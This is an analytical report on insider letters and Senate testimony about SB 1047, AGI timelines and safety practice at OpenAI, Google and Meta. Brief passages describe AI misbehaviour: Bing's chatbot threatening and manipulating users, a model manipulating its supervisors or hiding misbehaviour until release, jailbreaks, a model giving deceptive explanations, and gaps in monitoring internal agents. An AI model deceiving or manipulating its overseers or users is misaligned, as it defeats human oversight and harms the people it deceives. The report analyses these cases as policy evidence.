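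Both men said they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems". Several of their reasons had already come out by June: the exit contracts, the early test of GPT-4 in India and the firing of a colleague who had raised security concerns. They also cited threats and attempted manipulation of users by Bing's chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, and a major security breach at OpenAI, which claimed to have "strict internal security controls". They quoted Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people and wrote when he resigned in May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

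These are mostly reports of practice, and the two men linked nearly all of them to news stories or public posts. That made the letter easy to check, but legislators learned almost nothing new from it. In the item about India, Saunders and Kokotajlo described a premature deployment that violated OpenAI's internal safety procedures, but left out Microsoft's part in it, which had been included in June.

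Saunders and Kokotajlo admitted that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". That was a large concession to the bill's opponents, many of whom also thought existing models were not the problem. They disagreed about whether to wait for dangerous systems before regulating. A company that skips small precautions gives people reason to doubt that it will take big ones, but "only" is too strong, because nobody knew how OpenAI would behave with a system that its own staff considered truly dangerous.

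Two years later, legislators had more evidence to cite. In September 2026, sponsors of state frontier AI laws cited reports of AI agents hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They called these incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

The rest of the 2024 letter dealt with OpenAI's objections. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that the federal measures OpenAI preferred would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They saw no sign that Congress would pass anything stronger, and noted that if it did, the federal law could override California's. OpenAI had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul most of what the bill required. They called the fear of companies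 leaving California contrived, because the bill covered anyone who did business there. OpenAI had raised the same fear about leaving the European Union over its AI Act, and had not left.

Saunders and Kokotajlo were right about the federal bills. Kwon listed three that OpenAI supported, which backed the US AI Safety Institute, gave researchers access to AI resources and funded education. None would have blocked a dangerous release. Their criticism of Altman was less fair. They accused him of calling for regulation and then opposing it once it was proposed, but he had asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency, so OpenAI's preference for federal rules was at least consistent. They also wrote that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. Both had left the company months before it took a position on the bill, so they could only infer its motives.

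An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the two men's description of its position. The spokesperson again pointed to the federal bills and repeated that frontier safety rules should be federal, but did not address the list of safety failures.

Kokotajlo also told Lovely that SB 1047, if it became law, would not do the damage to AI progress that critics predicted. The bill did not become law, so his forecast was not tested.

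### The employees' statement of 9 September

The next insider document was shorter and had far more signatories. They warned that the most capable models "may soon pose severe risks", for instance by making biological weapons easier to obtain or by helping hackers attack critical infrastructure. They added that companies could feasibly test for such harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*.

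The sentence about danger reports a belief that includes a vague forecast. "May soon" gives no date, and the sentence does not mention AGI or extinction. The sentence about testing is more useful. Opponents had said that the science was too young and that developers could not meet the bill's demands, but people from the companies that would have to run the tests, some of them safety researchers, said the work was feasible. They did not show that the tests would catch every dangerous model, which was closer to Lofgren's concern.

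Axios reported that around 120 people signed, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113. Axios was clearly rounding, and both figures fit a total of more than 110. The bill's sponsors claimed more than 120 by the time of the veto, so a few people may have signed late.

The best-known signatories risked the least by signing. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, and he, Saunders and Kokotajlo had already backed the bill in public. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive had told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, also supported the bill. Leike signed as a former leader of safety research at OpenAI.

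The 37 signatories who worked for companies that opposed the bill, about a third of the total, took more of a risk. The San Francisco Standard, which Tech.co quotes, counted 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. In June, nobody then working at OpenAI had signed the Right to Warn letter by name.

People rarely contradict their employer in public without a serious reason, least of all at a company that had until recently threatened the equity of employees who left. The 37 signatures are therefore good evidence that these employees meant what they said, and they are hard to explain as marketing for companies that were lobbying against the bill. However, some signatories to the statement stayed anonymous, which reduced both their risk and the weight of their signatures.

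As with Kokotajlo's equity, taking a risk is evidence that a signer is sincere, not that the signer is right. Insiders also signed the veto petition. *Open Letter* lists Lukasz Kaiser, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, along with an engineer at Google and three people at Meta, the same number of Meta employees as signed the statement for the bill. (Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a New York University professor.) Kaiser was agreeing with his employer, so he risked less by signing. But he presumably knew as much about frontier models as most of the people who signed the statement for the bill, and a governor could not determine which side was right from where the signers worked.

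The 37 signatories were also a small share of their companies' staff. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and had grown since, so its 15 signatories made up less than 2 per cent. Google DeepMind employed more than 2,000 people, so its share was below 1 per cent. Meta had tens of thousands of employees, most of whom did not work on AI.

The staff who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never seen the statement. One anonymous researcher at a leading company told Lovely that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill, but this is one person's impression of one part of the workforce. Far more employees signed a July 2026 appeal that some company leaders also signed. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build tools for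 slowing AI development.

### What the letters could still change

The order of events limits how much influence anyone can claim for these documents. Bustamante records the votes and the main amendments.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | The state Senate passes SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 |
| 4 June | Current and former employees publish the Right to Warn letter |
| 15 August | Wiener makes his main amendments |
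| 22 August | Saunders and Kokotajlo publish their letter |
| 28–29 August | The Assembly passes the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approves the amended version by 30 to 9 |
| 9 September | More than 110 current and former employees publish their statement |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

The bill won its most lopsided vote two weeks before the first insider letter. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote a week after Wiener amended the text and six days before the Assembly voted, so at most they could have changed some votes on a bill whose content was nearly settled. The employees' statement came 11 days after the legislature had finished, when only Newsom could still act on the bill.

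On 6 September, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill. CalChamber (2024) agreed that promoting AI safety was critical but objected to the bill's liability and shutdown rules. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had already urged him to reject it. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures, including Mark Hamill of *Star Wars*, asked him to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

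### Newsom's veto message

Although Newsom rejected the bill, he wrote of "real threats posed by the technology" and agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (Newsom, 2024). He also disagreed with people who said there was "no problem here to solve".

He objected mainly to how the bill chose its targets. It singled out models by the cost and computing power needed to train them, but he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public could then feel safer than it was. He also complained that the bill didn't take into account whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict rules even for basic tasks.

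Newsom wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI's capabilities were developing. He praised federal work to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears in CalChamber's August account of Lofgren's letter. Newsom and Lofgren both accepted that AI could be dangerous and wanted better proof before regulating the largest models, but the phrase is too common to prove that she persuaded him.

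In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that leading AI minds had helped write the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". He also accused Newsom of saying both that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough. This accusation has some force, because a governor worried about small models could have asked for a wider bill. But expert involvement is not itself empirical evidence, and Newsom was asking for data on which models were dangerous.

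Insiders were well placed to supply such data, since some had seen unpublished test results, but neither letter contained any. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote about OpenAI's conduct, and the employees wrote about their beliefs. Neither Newsom's message nor Wiener's response mentioned the letters. Wiener again relied on the companies' own admission that the risks were real and on the support of Hinton and Bengio.

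Newsom then appointed a working group to advise on AI safety. While the group was working, Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, with the two parts of SB 1047 that he considered least controversial: a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers.

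## September 2024 Senate testimony on how soon AGI might come

On 17 September 2024, twelve days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, four insiders testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. William Saunders gave his own estimate of when AGI might arrive, and Helen Toner reported when company staff expected it. The insider letters supporting SB 1047 had included no such estimates.

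Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican, as in 2023. The hearing was subtitled "Insiders' Perspectives" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of AI*, 2024) and was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to the announcement distributed by Publicnow (2024). Welcoming the witnesses, Hawley said that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in their rosy predictions, and that he thought these four had less reason to make such predictions.

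Toner had served on OpenAI's board for two and a half years and knew researchers across the industry through her policy work. Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI, on a team looking for ways to help people understand and control AI systems, before he resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, had worked at Microsoft and then at Google, where she started a team on ethical AI. By 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though she spoke for herself. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023.

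Harris told the senators that AGI was outside his field, and Mitchell doubted that the term meant much. Toner and Saunders, who both knew OpenAI best, therefore gave almost all the testimony on timelines.

### What Toner said company staff expected

Toner devoted her written statement to AGI, the subject on which she thought AI companies and policy circles differed most. She wrote that policy circles often dismissed AGI as science fiction or marketing, while many company staff thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought they could do so in as little as one to three. She named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI as companies with the explicit goal of building AGI.

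Toner also explained why staff believed it. The researchers who built ChatGPT saw it as part of a steady trend going back more than ten years, with plenty of room for further progress, although it may have looked like a one-off leap to the public. Many of them also thought that success could be extremely dangerous. She supported this point with public statements, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

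Toner was well placed to report what people at the AI companies believed, but she had no survey and gave only "many" and "some" as quantities. Senators could not tell whether the people who expected AGI in one to three years were a few enthusiasts or a third of the research staff, or which of the seven companies they worked for. Later in the hearing, Saunders said that a lot of people inside OpenAI talked about similar dates. This supported her account only for OpenAI, the company they had in common.

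Toner thought human-level AI within a decade or two was a real possibility, even if the shortest estimates proved wrong, and that this called for significant preparation now. She did not adopt the short estimates as her own or claim to know the date.

Staff opinion alone could not support that judgement, because people who work on AGI are a self-selected group. Toner's better argument was that there was no agreed way to measure progress towards AGI, so a legislator who was sure it was 50 years away had no better method than an engineer who was sure it was three years away.

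When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public, Toner replied that it depended entirely on how fast the research moved. She had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, but was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong, which she thought they might well be.

### Saunders's three years and his 10 per cent

Saunders made two separate forecasts. The first, in his prepared statement, used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which he took to mean systems that could act on their own for long periods and do most human jobs. He said that significant gaps remained but that it was plausible someone could build such a system "in as little as three years".

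Saunders's word "plausible" does not specify a probability, and his phrase "as little as" gives the shortest time AGI might take without giving the longest. His testimony would therefore be consistent with AGI arriving in 2035.

The second forecast came in the last minutes of the hearing, after Blumenthal asked when AI would be as smart as people and told the witnesses they did not have to answer. According to Hendrix's transcript, Saunders said he had put the chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" at 10 per cent or more over roughly the next three years, though it would probably take longer, perhaps five or ten years. He said he had not felt comfortable working for a company that would not take the possibility seriously.

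So Saunders thought the danger was more likely to arrive after the three years than within them. He argued for acting anyway because of what was at stake, just as people insure houses that will probably not burn down. He did not do the arithmetic, though it is simple.

Let *p* be the chance that somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous system within three years, and *q* the chance that this system then causes a catastrophe if nobody has prepared. Let *r* be the share of that danger that a law would remove, *L* the loss from the catastrophe and *C* the cost of the law. On expected cost alone, the law is worth passing if

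*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Saunders estimated only *p*, which he put at 0.1 or more. If, for illustration, *p* and *q* are both 0.1 and the law would remove a fifth of the danger, so that *r* is 0.2, their product is 0.002. A law that cost $1 billion would then be worth passing if the catastrophe would cost more than $500 billion, which is plausible for an engineered pandemic. For a disaster that caused $500 million in damage, the threshold in SB 1047, the law could cost no more than $1 million and still be worth passing.

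The result also depends on *p*. If Saunders's estimate was ten times too high, the catastrophe would have to cost more than $5 trillion for the $1 billion law to be worth its cost. Someone who thinks that human extinction is possible will still support the law, because no realistic cost outweighs extinction. But then almost any probability would justify the law, including one that a witness had made up, and a sceptical legislator has reason to distrust an argument that reaches the same conclusion whatever probability is used.

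Saunders also left the event vague. His 10 per cent is the chance that a system exists that *could be* catastrophically dangerous, so the chance of an actual catastrophe must be lower. He did not say how much harm counts as catastrophic, or whether a system counts if its developer keeps it contained. His use of the past tense makes it unclear when the three years began. If he made the estimate before he resigned, they began by February 2024.

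He told Blumenthal that companies should test their systems for dangerous capabilities, and that extra legal requirements should apply only once a system had them. Toner recommended the same approach in her statement, under the name "if-then commitments". If the short timelines are wrong, companies would avoid most of the burden of such a law, so *C* would be small.

Much then depends on whether the tests can detect the danger. Toner had told the senators that the science of measuring AI risks was "extremely immature", so a dangerous system could pass even if the company tested it honestly.

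### How Blumenthal used the timelines

Blumenthal had read the written statements before the hearing and used Toner's dates in his opening remarks. He said the idea that AGI might match or surpass human intelligence in 10 or 20 years was no longer so far off, and called it "very far from science fiction." He said one to three years was "the latest prediction, in fact, before this committee."

Blumenthal kept some of the uncertainty by saying "might" and giving the longer range first, but he left out who held these views. Toner had written that *some staff* expected AGI in one to three years, while Blumenthal's version gave the committee a prediction that nobody had made. The closest was Saunders's statement that three years was plausible. The word "latest" also implied that the shorter estimate had replaced the longer one, whereas Toner had described colleagues who disagreed at the same time.

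Rachel Leach noticed a similar habit across the subcommittee's six AI hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that senators often lost the qualifications in industry testimony and spoke as though the claims had been proven. Her examples concern promised benefits, such as curing cancer, and come from the 2023 hearings. Blumenthal's opening remarks suggest that the same thing can happen to warnings. (Leach would not welcome the comparison entirely, as she regards much talk of AGI as hype.)

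Some coverage went further than Blumenthal. In an opinion piece for TIME, Daniel Colson cited the hearing in arguing that AGI was no longer a distant speculation but "an impending reality". He quoted Toner's testimony, which is evidence of what engineers expect but does not show that AGI is impending.

Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account on the university technology policy centre's blog, lists whistleblower protection, research and training, and independent oversight as the recurring recommendations. It includes AGI among the senators' worries but gives no dates. This fairly reflects the hearing, where senators asked mostly about deepfakes, elections, privacy, child safety and how the companies handled safety. Only Blumenthal asked for a date, in his last question.

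### The dissent on the panel

Mitchell rejected that question. She said she did not know what it meant for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, even though she had worked for years on how to evaluate such systems. She understood what it meant for a system to do well on many tasks that people also do, but she thought it was a mistake to group those tasks together and call the result human-like.

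In her written testimony, Mitchell called "general purpose" a myth. She argued that developers train a model on a vast amount of data that happens to contain examples of many tasks, and that people who call the model general are declining to say which tasks those are. She also doubted claims that models gain abilities they weren't trained for, such as Google's claim that its PaLM model could translate between Bengali and English without having seen paired sentences in the two languages. She said developers seldom know their training data well enough to be sure.

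If Mitchell is right, a forecast of AGI in three years has a basic defect, because nobody has said what would make it true. Toner thought policy could manage without a perfect definition. Policymakers can probably decide whether to prepare without one, but they need one to check a dated forecast.

Mitchell then suggested that companies build models for particular tasks, which people could analyse and control more easily. This remains a reasonable argument about safety, but it has proved a less reliable guide to where the technology was going, because general models later matched or beat specialised ones at some of the tasks the specialised ones were built for.

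She also addressed catastrophic risk, writing that a model might activate weapons while giving deceptive explanations, and that this was most likely if its training data contained similar material. Rigorous study of how data shapes behaviour would therefore help with both present and existential harms.

Harris reached much the same view. A sociologist by training, he had attended conferences at Stuart Russell's invitation with hundreds of computer scientists who had dedicated their careers to stopping AI from wiping out humanity. He found it hard to decide whether they were right, but he disagreed with almost nothing they said about policy. Like them, he wanted licensing, registration, legal liability and ways to trace AI-generated content. He told Blumenthal the good news was that the date of AGI "might not be that important".

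Much of what the witnesses proposed, including measures Toner recommended, would help whether or not AGI came soon, which is a useful point to make to legislators tired of arguing about the future. But some measures, such as labels on AI-generated images, would not stop a foreign government from stealing a model, which was one of Saunders's main worries. The expected date of AGI also affects how much to spend and what to do first, as Toner's answer to Hawley showed.

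Blumenthal immediately agreed with Harris, saying that the date was not that important because people were already suffering from abuses of AI. He added that he would not believe anybody who told him not to worry for five or ten years, because the consequences of getting it wrong were so disastrous. Disastrous consequences justify preparing in case such a forecast is wrong, but they do not make the forecast less likely to be right.

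His comparison with pandemics was better. About a century passed between the 1918 flu and the next great pandemic, but nobody in 1919 could have known that the next one wouldn't come within ten years. This argument did not depend on the one-to-three-year prediction he had opened with.

### The gold medal that o1 did not win

Saunders cited one publicly checkable piece of evidence for rapid progress, OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI had announced o1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers, five days before the hearing. Saunders testified that the new system had gone from failing to qualify for a prestigious international computer science competition to "winning a gold medal", and had done better than he had after years of training for it in high school.

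OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a less impressive result. The company trained o1 further on programming and entered the resulting model in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile.

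The gold-level score, 362.14, came from a separate test in which OpenAI allowed the model 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the limit.

The model produced a great many candidate programs for each problem. Under the contest rules, OpenAI's system had to choose which 50 to submit, partly by running them on test cases and partly with a learned scoring function. Random choices would have averaged only 156 points. With 10,000 submissions, the system hardly needed to choose, because the official grading would reveal which programs worked. The difference matters because recognising the right solution is a large part of a programmer's job, and programmers rarely have an answer key to try 10,000 guesses against.

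Saunders was therefore wrong about the medal and about which model had come close to it. He was probably sincere, since anyone could read the real figures on OpenAI's website. None of the senators questioned the claim.

He was right about the direction. In simulated contests on the programming site Codeforces, with only ten submissions allowed, the specially trained model did better than 93 per cent of human competitors. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May, had done better than 11 per cent.

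Saunders's claim to the Senate about the medal was false when he made it but close to true eleven months later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*, OpenAI's entry reached gold level at the 2025 olympiad within the 50-submission limit, and only five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of it. This time OpenAI used a group of general models instead of training one specially for the contest.

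### The three-year window in late 2026

Saunders's three years, counted from the hearing, end on 17 September 2027. More than two of them have passed, and AI has advanced far beyond a mid-ranking result in a school programming contest. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for 167 years, and proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory. It adds that people still set the research agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

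That last point counts against calling these systems AGI under the definition Saunders used, which requires them to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Most paid work is also very different from proving theorems. Mitchell's description, a system that does well on many different tasks, fits the AI of 2026 better than any claim that it has or has not reached human level.

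In September 2026, Google DeepMind set up an institute to study what should follow AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the company believes AGI is close. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis said in October that he expected AGI within two to three years. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) interprets this as 2028 or perhaps 2029, and notes that the company must still overcome several technical limits.

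Shane Legg, another co-founder, expects "minimal AGI" sooner, with a 65% chance of it arriving before 2028. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reported that his estimate was provisional. It is still higher than the 50% chance of AGI by 2027 that Daniel Kokotajlo gave in June 2024, which looked extreme at the time.

| Whose forecast | Made in | Forecast | When it falls due |
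|---|---|---|---|
| Some company staff, according to Toner | September 2024 | AGI in one to three years | September 2025 to September 2027 |
| Many company staff, according to Toner | September 2024 | AGI within 10 or 20 years | 2034 to 2044 |
| Saunders | September 2024 | AGI plausible in as little as three years | September 2027 at the earliest |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |
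| Legg | November 2026 | 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 |

Hassabis and Legg work at the same company, but their forecasts differ by up to two years, perhaps because they define AGI differently. Legg's "Minimal AGI" sounds like a modest standard. Hassabis requires human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. To pass, an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Very few jobs require that, so a system could meet OpenAI's definition within Saunders's window and still fail Hassabis's test.

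Both men also run a company that sells AI, so the suspicion about Altman's warnings in 2023 applies to them too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, provides some evidence on how far to discount what such people say, by scoring forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and only slightly. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

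Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although he rates his own forecasts as too slow. His rule also comes from short-range predictions. If applied to Hassabis's two to three years, it would give a range of two to nine years.

Anyone at an AI company who expected AGI within one or two years of the hearing was wrong by the standards that Hassabis and Legg apply. This does not contradict Toner's testimony, because she said only that some people held such beliefs. For those who expected AGI within three years, the period ends in September 2027.

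Saunders's 10 per cent estimate will be harder to judge. He thought it more likely that nobody would have built a catastrophically dangerous system by then, so the absence of one would not prove him wrong. If somebody has built one, people will still have to agree that it counts.

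## September 2024 Senate testimony on safeguards inside AI companies

At the same hearing, the four witnesses described how AI companies treated safety. Company records could confirm or refute most of their claims, but some of those claims were secondhand. Saunders spoke about systems he had used at OpenAI and a team he had belonged to. Toner relied mainly on press reports, even for an episode that happened while she was on OpenAI's board.

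### Who could have stolen GPT-4

Saunders said OpenAI had not prioritized its internal security. He wrote that for "long periods of time", vulnerabilities would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. In Hendrix's transcript, he says "employees" instead of "engineers", which would widen the group, though he probably meant nothing by the change.

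Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recover the copy. Saunders told Blumenthal that security had to come first, because thieves might otherwise steal a new system before its developers had worked out what it could do. A foreign intelligence service would not need to hack the company if it could recruit one of several hundred people with access.

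Saunders knew first-hand what the vulnerabilities would have let him do. But he gave no dates and did not say what the vulnerabilities were or whether anyone had used them, and no senator asked. Describing them at a public hearing might have helped a thief, and Saunders still owed OpenAI confidentiality, but the committee could have asked for the details in private.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, had separately made a similar complaint about weak protection against espionage. OpenAI said publicly that it had strict internal controls. Neither side has published evidence of which weaknesses existed or when OpenAI fixed them, so the claim remains unverified. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, which are related to what Saunders said about staff and GPT-4 but do not confirm it.

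### The end of the Superalignment team

Saunders had worked on the OpenAI team that later became Superalignment, and he explained to the senators why its task was hard. Human supervisors train a model by rewarding it when it appears to be doing the right thing, which works as long as they can tell whether it is. A system that could manipulate them, or hide its misbehaviour until release, would receive the same rewards as an honest one.

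OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Saunders testified that the team had to work out its methods as it went along, and that its leaders and many of its most important researchers quit after a struggle for resources. He had left in February 2024, so he could have seen the shortage himself, but he was gone by the time Leike and Sutskever resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team three months later.

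Blumenthal read aloud part of Leike's resignation statement, in which Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they "finally reached a breaking point". He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generation of models, and worried that it was not on course to do so. Leike also wrote in May that his team had sometimes been short of computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received the share of computing power OpenAI had promised it.

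Leike had joined Anthropic, a competitor, by the time of the hearing, but he published his criticism before announcing the move. Sutskever fits Saunders's account less well. He said in his farewell message that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely, and he did not complain about resources.

Altman replied to Leike in May that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Nobody disputes that the team ended, and there is good evidence that it was short of computing power. Only OpenAI's allocation records could show how large the shortfall was.

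Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether they agreed with Leike. Saunders, who had reported to Leike, took him to mean that OpenAI was not ready for models that could help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out unprecedented cyberattacks. He pointed out that people could still "jailbreak" every AI system, or persuade it to give help its developer had tried to block. A company could tolerate that weakness in a chatbot that gave bad advice, but it would need a solution before releasing a model that was useful to millions of people and could help a few of them build a weapon.

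### Microsoft, India and the Deployment Safety Board

Toner wrote in her statement that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she meant, she gave two examples.

One concerned the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies agreed on capability levels, and a model that reached one triggered a review before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft dated the process to 2021 and stressed that no regulator had required it.

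Toner told the senators that Microsoft, while planning a very important launch, released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval. She was an OpenAI director at the time and may have known about the release firsthand, but she cited public reporting and said that confidentiality limited what she could add. Her testimony added the number of users to Daniel Kokotajlo's June account and gave it a former director's support. The best corroboration came from Microsoft, which had first denied Kokotajlo's account and then admitted it was true.

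The denial may have been an honest mistake. In February 2023, after Bing's chatbot told a journalist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing chatbots in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have come across Sydney months before that conversation. If Microsoft moved an existing test from an older model to GPT-4, its press office might not have known, which would be an innocent explanation for the false statement but not for skipping the review.

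A sworn account of another attempt to avoid a safety review emerged in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. She described a board that reviewed new models before release, which fits the Deployment Safety Board.

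Murati now runs a rival company, and Musk also owns one. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But those claims were about OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a commercial company, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled Murati.

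### The launch of GPT-4o

Toner's other example was GPT-4o, the model behind a new voice assistant, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. She said the launch came the day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage it, and that people inside OpenAI had raised concerns about the company's inability to fully carry out its safety commitments. She was relaying others' reports on this point, and noted that she had left the board six months before the launch.

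According to a newspaper report carried by the Sun Journal, three people who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation said that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to rush a new set of tests to meet a date chosen by the company's leaders. The tests were meant to stop the technology from causing catastrophic harm, and OpenAI had promised the White House the previous summer that it would test new models rigorously. Before the testing began, the company invited employees to a party to celebrate the model.

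The party did not oblige OpenAI to release the model, but it suggests that the company's leaders did not expect the tests to change their plans. OpenAI said at the time that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. Both accounts could be true if the team ran every test in less time than it wanted. None of the three people said that the rush had caused OpenAI to miss a dangerous ability, so the episode is evidence about who controlled the schedule, but little evidence about how dangerous GPT-4o was.

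### Two teams at Meta, and a meeting at Google

David Evan Harris had worked on the Civic Integrity and Responsible AI teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) wrote that "today, those teams do not exist". He was right, since Facebook had broken up Civic Integrity in December 2020 and Meta had split up Responsible AI in November 2023, moving most of its staff to work on generative AI products.

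Three months before the hearing, in a letter to Senator Mark Warner about elections, Meta (2024) claimed to have around 40,000 people working on safety and security and to have invested more than $20 billion in this work since 2016. This gives a very different picture from the testimony, but both can be true, because a company can close the specialist team that studies its AI systems and still employ thousands of people to keep harmful posts off its platforms. The figure of 40,000 also does not show how many of those people could question an AI product before its launch.

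Harris also said that trust and safety teams had "shrunk dramatically" across the industry. When Blumenthal asked whether this was true of every company, Harris warned him that he would not like the answer. He then named TikTok as an exception, saying it had hired many of the people the other companies had let go.

Mitchell told Blumenthal that technology companies find it useful to have responsible AI teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but usually leave those teams out when making critical decisions about how to develop the technology. She had led such a team at Google, and friends elsewhere in the industry had told her about similar problems.

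Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, so Blumenthal was not quite right when he said that all four witnesses had left their companies over safety concerns. Google said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. The firing came after she criticised its treatment of Timnit Gebru, her co-lead on the ethical AI team. Mitchell therefore had a possible grievance, and her direct experience of Google was more than three years old.

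A New York Times article that Harris attached to his testimony describes a later meeting at Google, in December 2022, after ChatGPT's success had alarmed the company. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, opened a safety review by announcing that the company was going ahead with a chatbot. One topic for discussion was "What are we missing in order to fast-track approvals?" The reviewers agreed to a compromise in which Google would limit the release and call the chatbot an experiment.

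Jen Gennai, Google's director of responsible innovation, attended that meeting and later told the newspaper about it, so the company did have safety staff in the room on that occasion. But Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had already decided to release AI products, and the reviewers could influence only how Google did it. A Google spokeswoman said the group could not decide even that. The episode supports Mitchell's complaint about influence more than her remark about the room. Her complaint does not apply to every company, as Amanda Askell's experience at Anthropic showed.

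### Deadlines and promotions

Blumenthal asked whether companies rewarded employees for safety or for getting products to market. Saunders answered that OpenAI would start telling customers it would ship by a certain date before it decided how much safety work to do, and that office politics affected that decision. He said OpenAI also had a goal called "maintaining research velocity", which made it reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers down.

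Toner had made the same point about the industry in her written statement. She wrote that some companies set a launch date and did whatever safety work they could fit in before it, and that they should instead have waited to launch until the product met a clear safety standard.

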